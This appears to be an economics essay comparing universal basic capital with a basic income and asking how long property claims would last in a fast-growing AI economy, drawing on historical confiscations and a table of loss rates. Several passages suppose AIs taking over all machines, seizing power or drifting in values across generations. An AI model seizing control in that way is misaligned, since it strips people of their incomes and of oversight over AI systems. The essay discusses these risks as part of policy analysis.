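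Universal basic capital would give everyone a right to part of the income from capital, while under a universal basic income, owners would keep the capital and the government would pay everyone from taxes on it. At first the results can be identical. Distributing 40% of capital income equally reduces the gap between a rich owner and a poor one by 40% under either policy.

As the economy grows, income from universal capital rises automatically with total capital income, but a basic income rises only if the government raises it. A basic income that starts at 20% of average income and rises by 10% a year while the economy grows by 30% a year would be less than 4% of average income after ten years. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases, hide assets or move them abroad, though they call this prediction speculative.

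They also say people should not be able to sell or accumulate their universal capital. Otherwise many might sell as soon as they needed money, as samurai and South Korean landlords did with their bonds. The Osage headrights, equal shares that still pay despite widespread theft, are probably the closest historical example of universal capital.

Alaska's reduced dividends show a risk that both policies share. If the government controls the fund, a right to its income is only as secure as the law that sets the payments. Growiec and colleagues also assume that people avoid an AI takeover, since AIs that seized all the machines could set human incomes at any level, including zero.

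### How AI differs from the earlier cases

In most earlier confiscations, some people lost property and others, such as tenants or settlers, gained it. If AIs took everything, all of humanity would lose. If people stayed in control, those without capital would have a strong reason to vote for a share of it. The rich could then lose much of their property without any loss to humanity as a whole.

Support could also become very cheap. Paying everyone alive today $50,000 a year would cost about three and a half times the world's current output. If output grew a thousandfold, which takes about 26 years at 30% a year, the same payments would cost about 0.35% of it. But a low cost does not guarantee payment, since India's Parliament abolished the privy purses when they cost about a thousandth of central government spending.

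The biggest difference may be that engineers can try to choose what AIs want, whereas no landlord could design tenants who didn't want to own the land. If AIs reliably wanted people to prosper, people would hardly need property rights to protect them. But Salib and Goldstein say nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people want. Assadi expects the first advanced AIs to be easy to align, but thinks values will drift as companies and AIs create later generations.

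### Does the danger follow growth or the calendar?

Even a perfect record of how long past claims lasted would support more than one estimate for a faster-growing economy. Suppose half of all passive claims disappeared every 70 years at 2% annual growth. Output quadruples in that time, so the losses could come from economic change, the passage of time, or both. The table shows how long half the claims would take to disappear under each assumption.

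| What drives the losses | 2% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Growth: half of claims disappear each time output quadruples | 70 years | 5 years |
| Calendar time: a hazard of 1% a year | 69 years | 69 years |
| Both: each adds 0.5 points to the hazard at 2% growth | 69 years | 10 years |

Faster growth would probably bring some dangers sooner. New industries and new kinds of AI would appear earlier, and today's owners could lose their influence earlier too. Other dangers wouldn't speed up, because elections are held every few years and inheritance taxes are due when someone dies.

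The most destructive losses fit neither pattern well. The samurai lost their stipends eight years after a change of government, and Russian owners lost their property within months of a revolution. If AIs or a small group of people took power, the fate of human property would depend mainly on what they wanted, and this could happen at any rate of growth.
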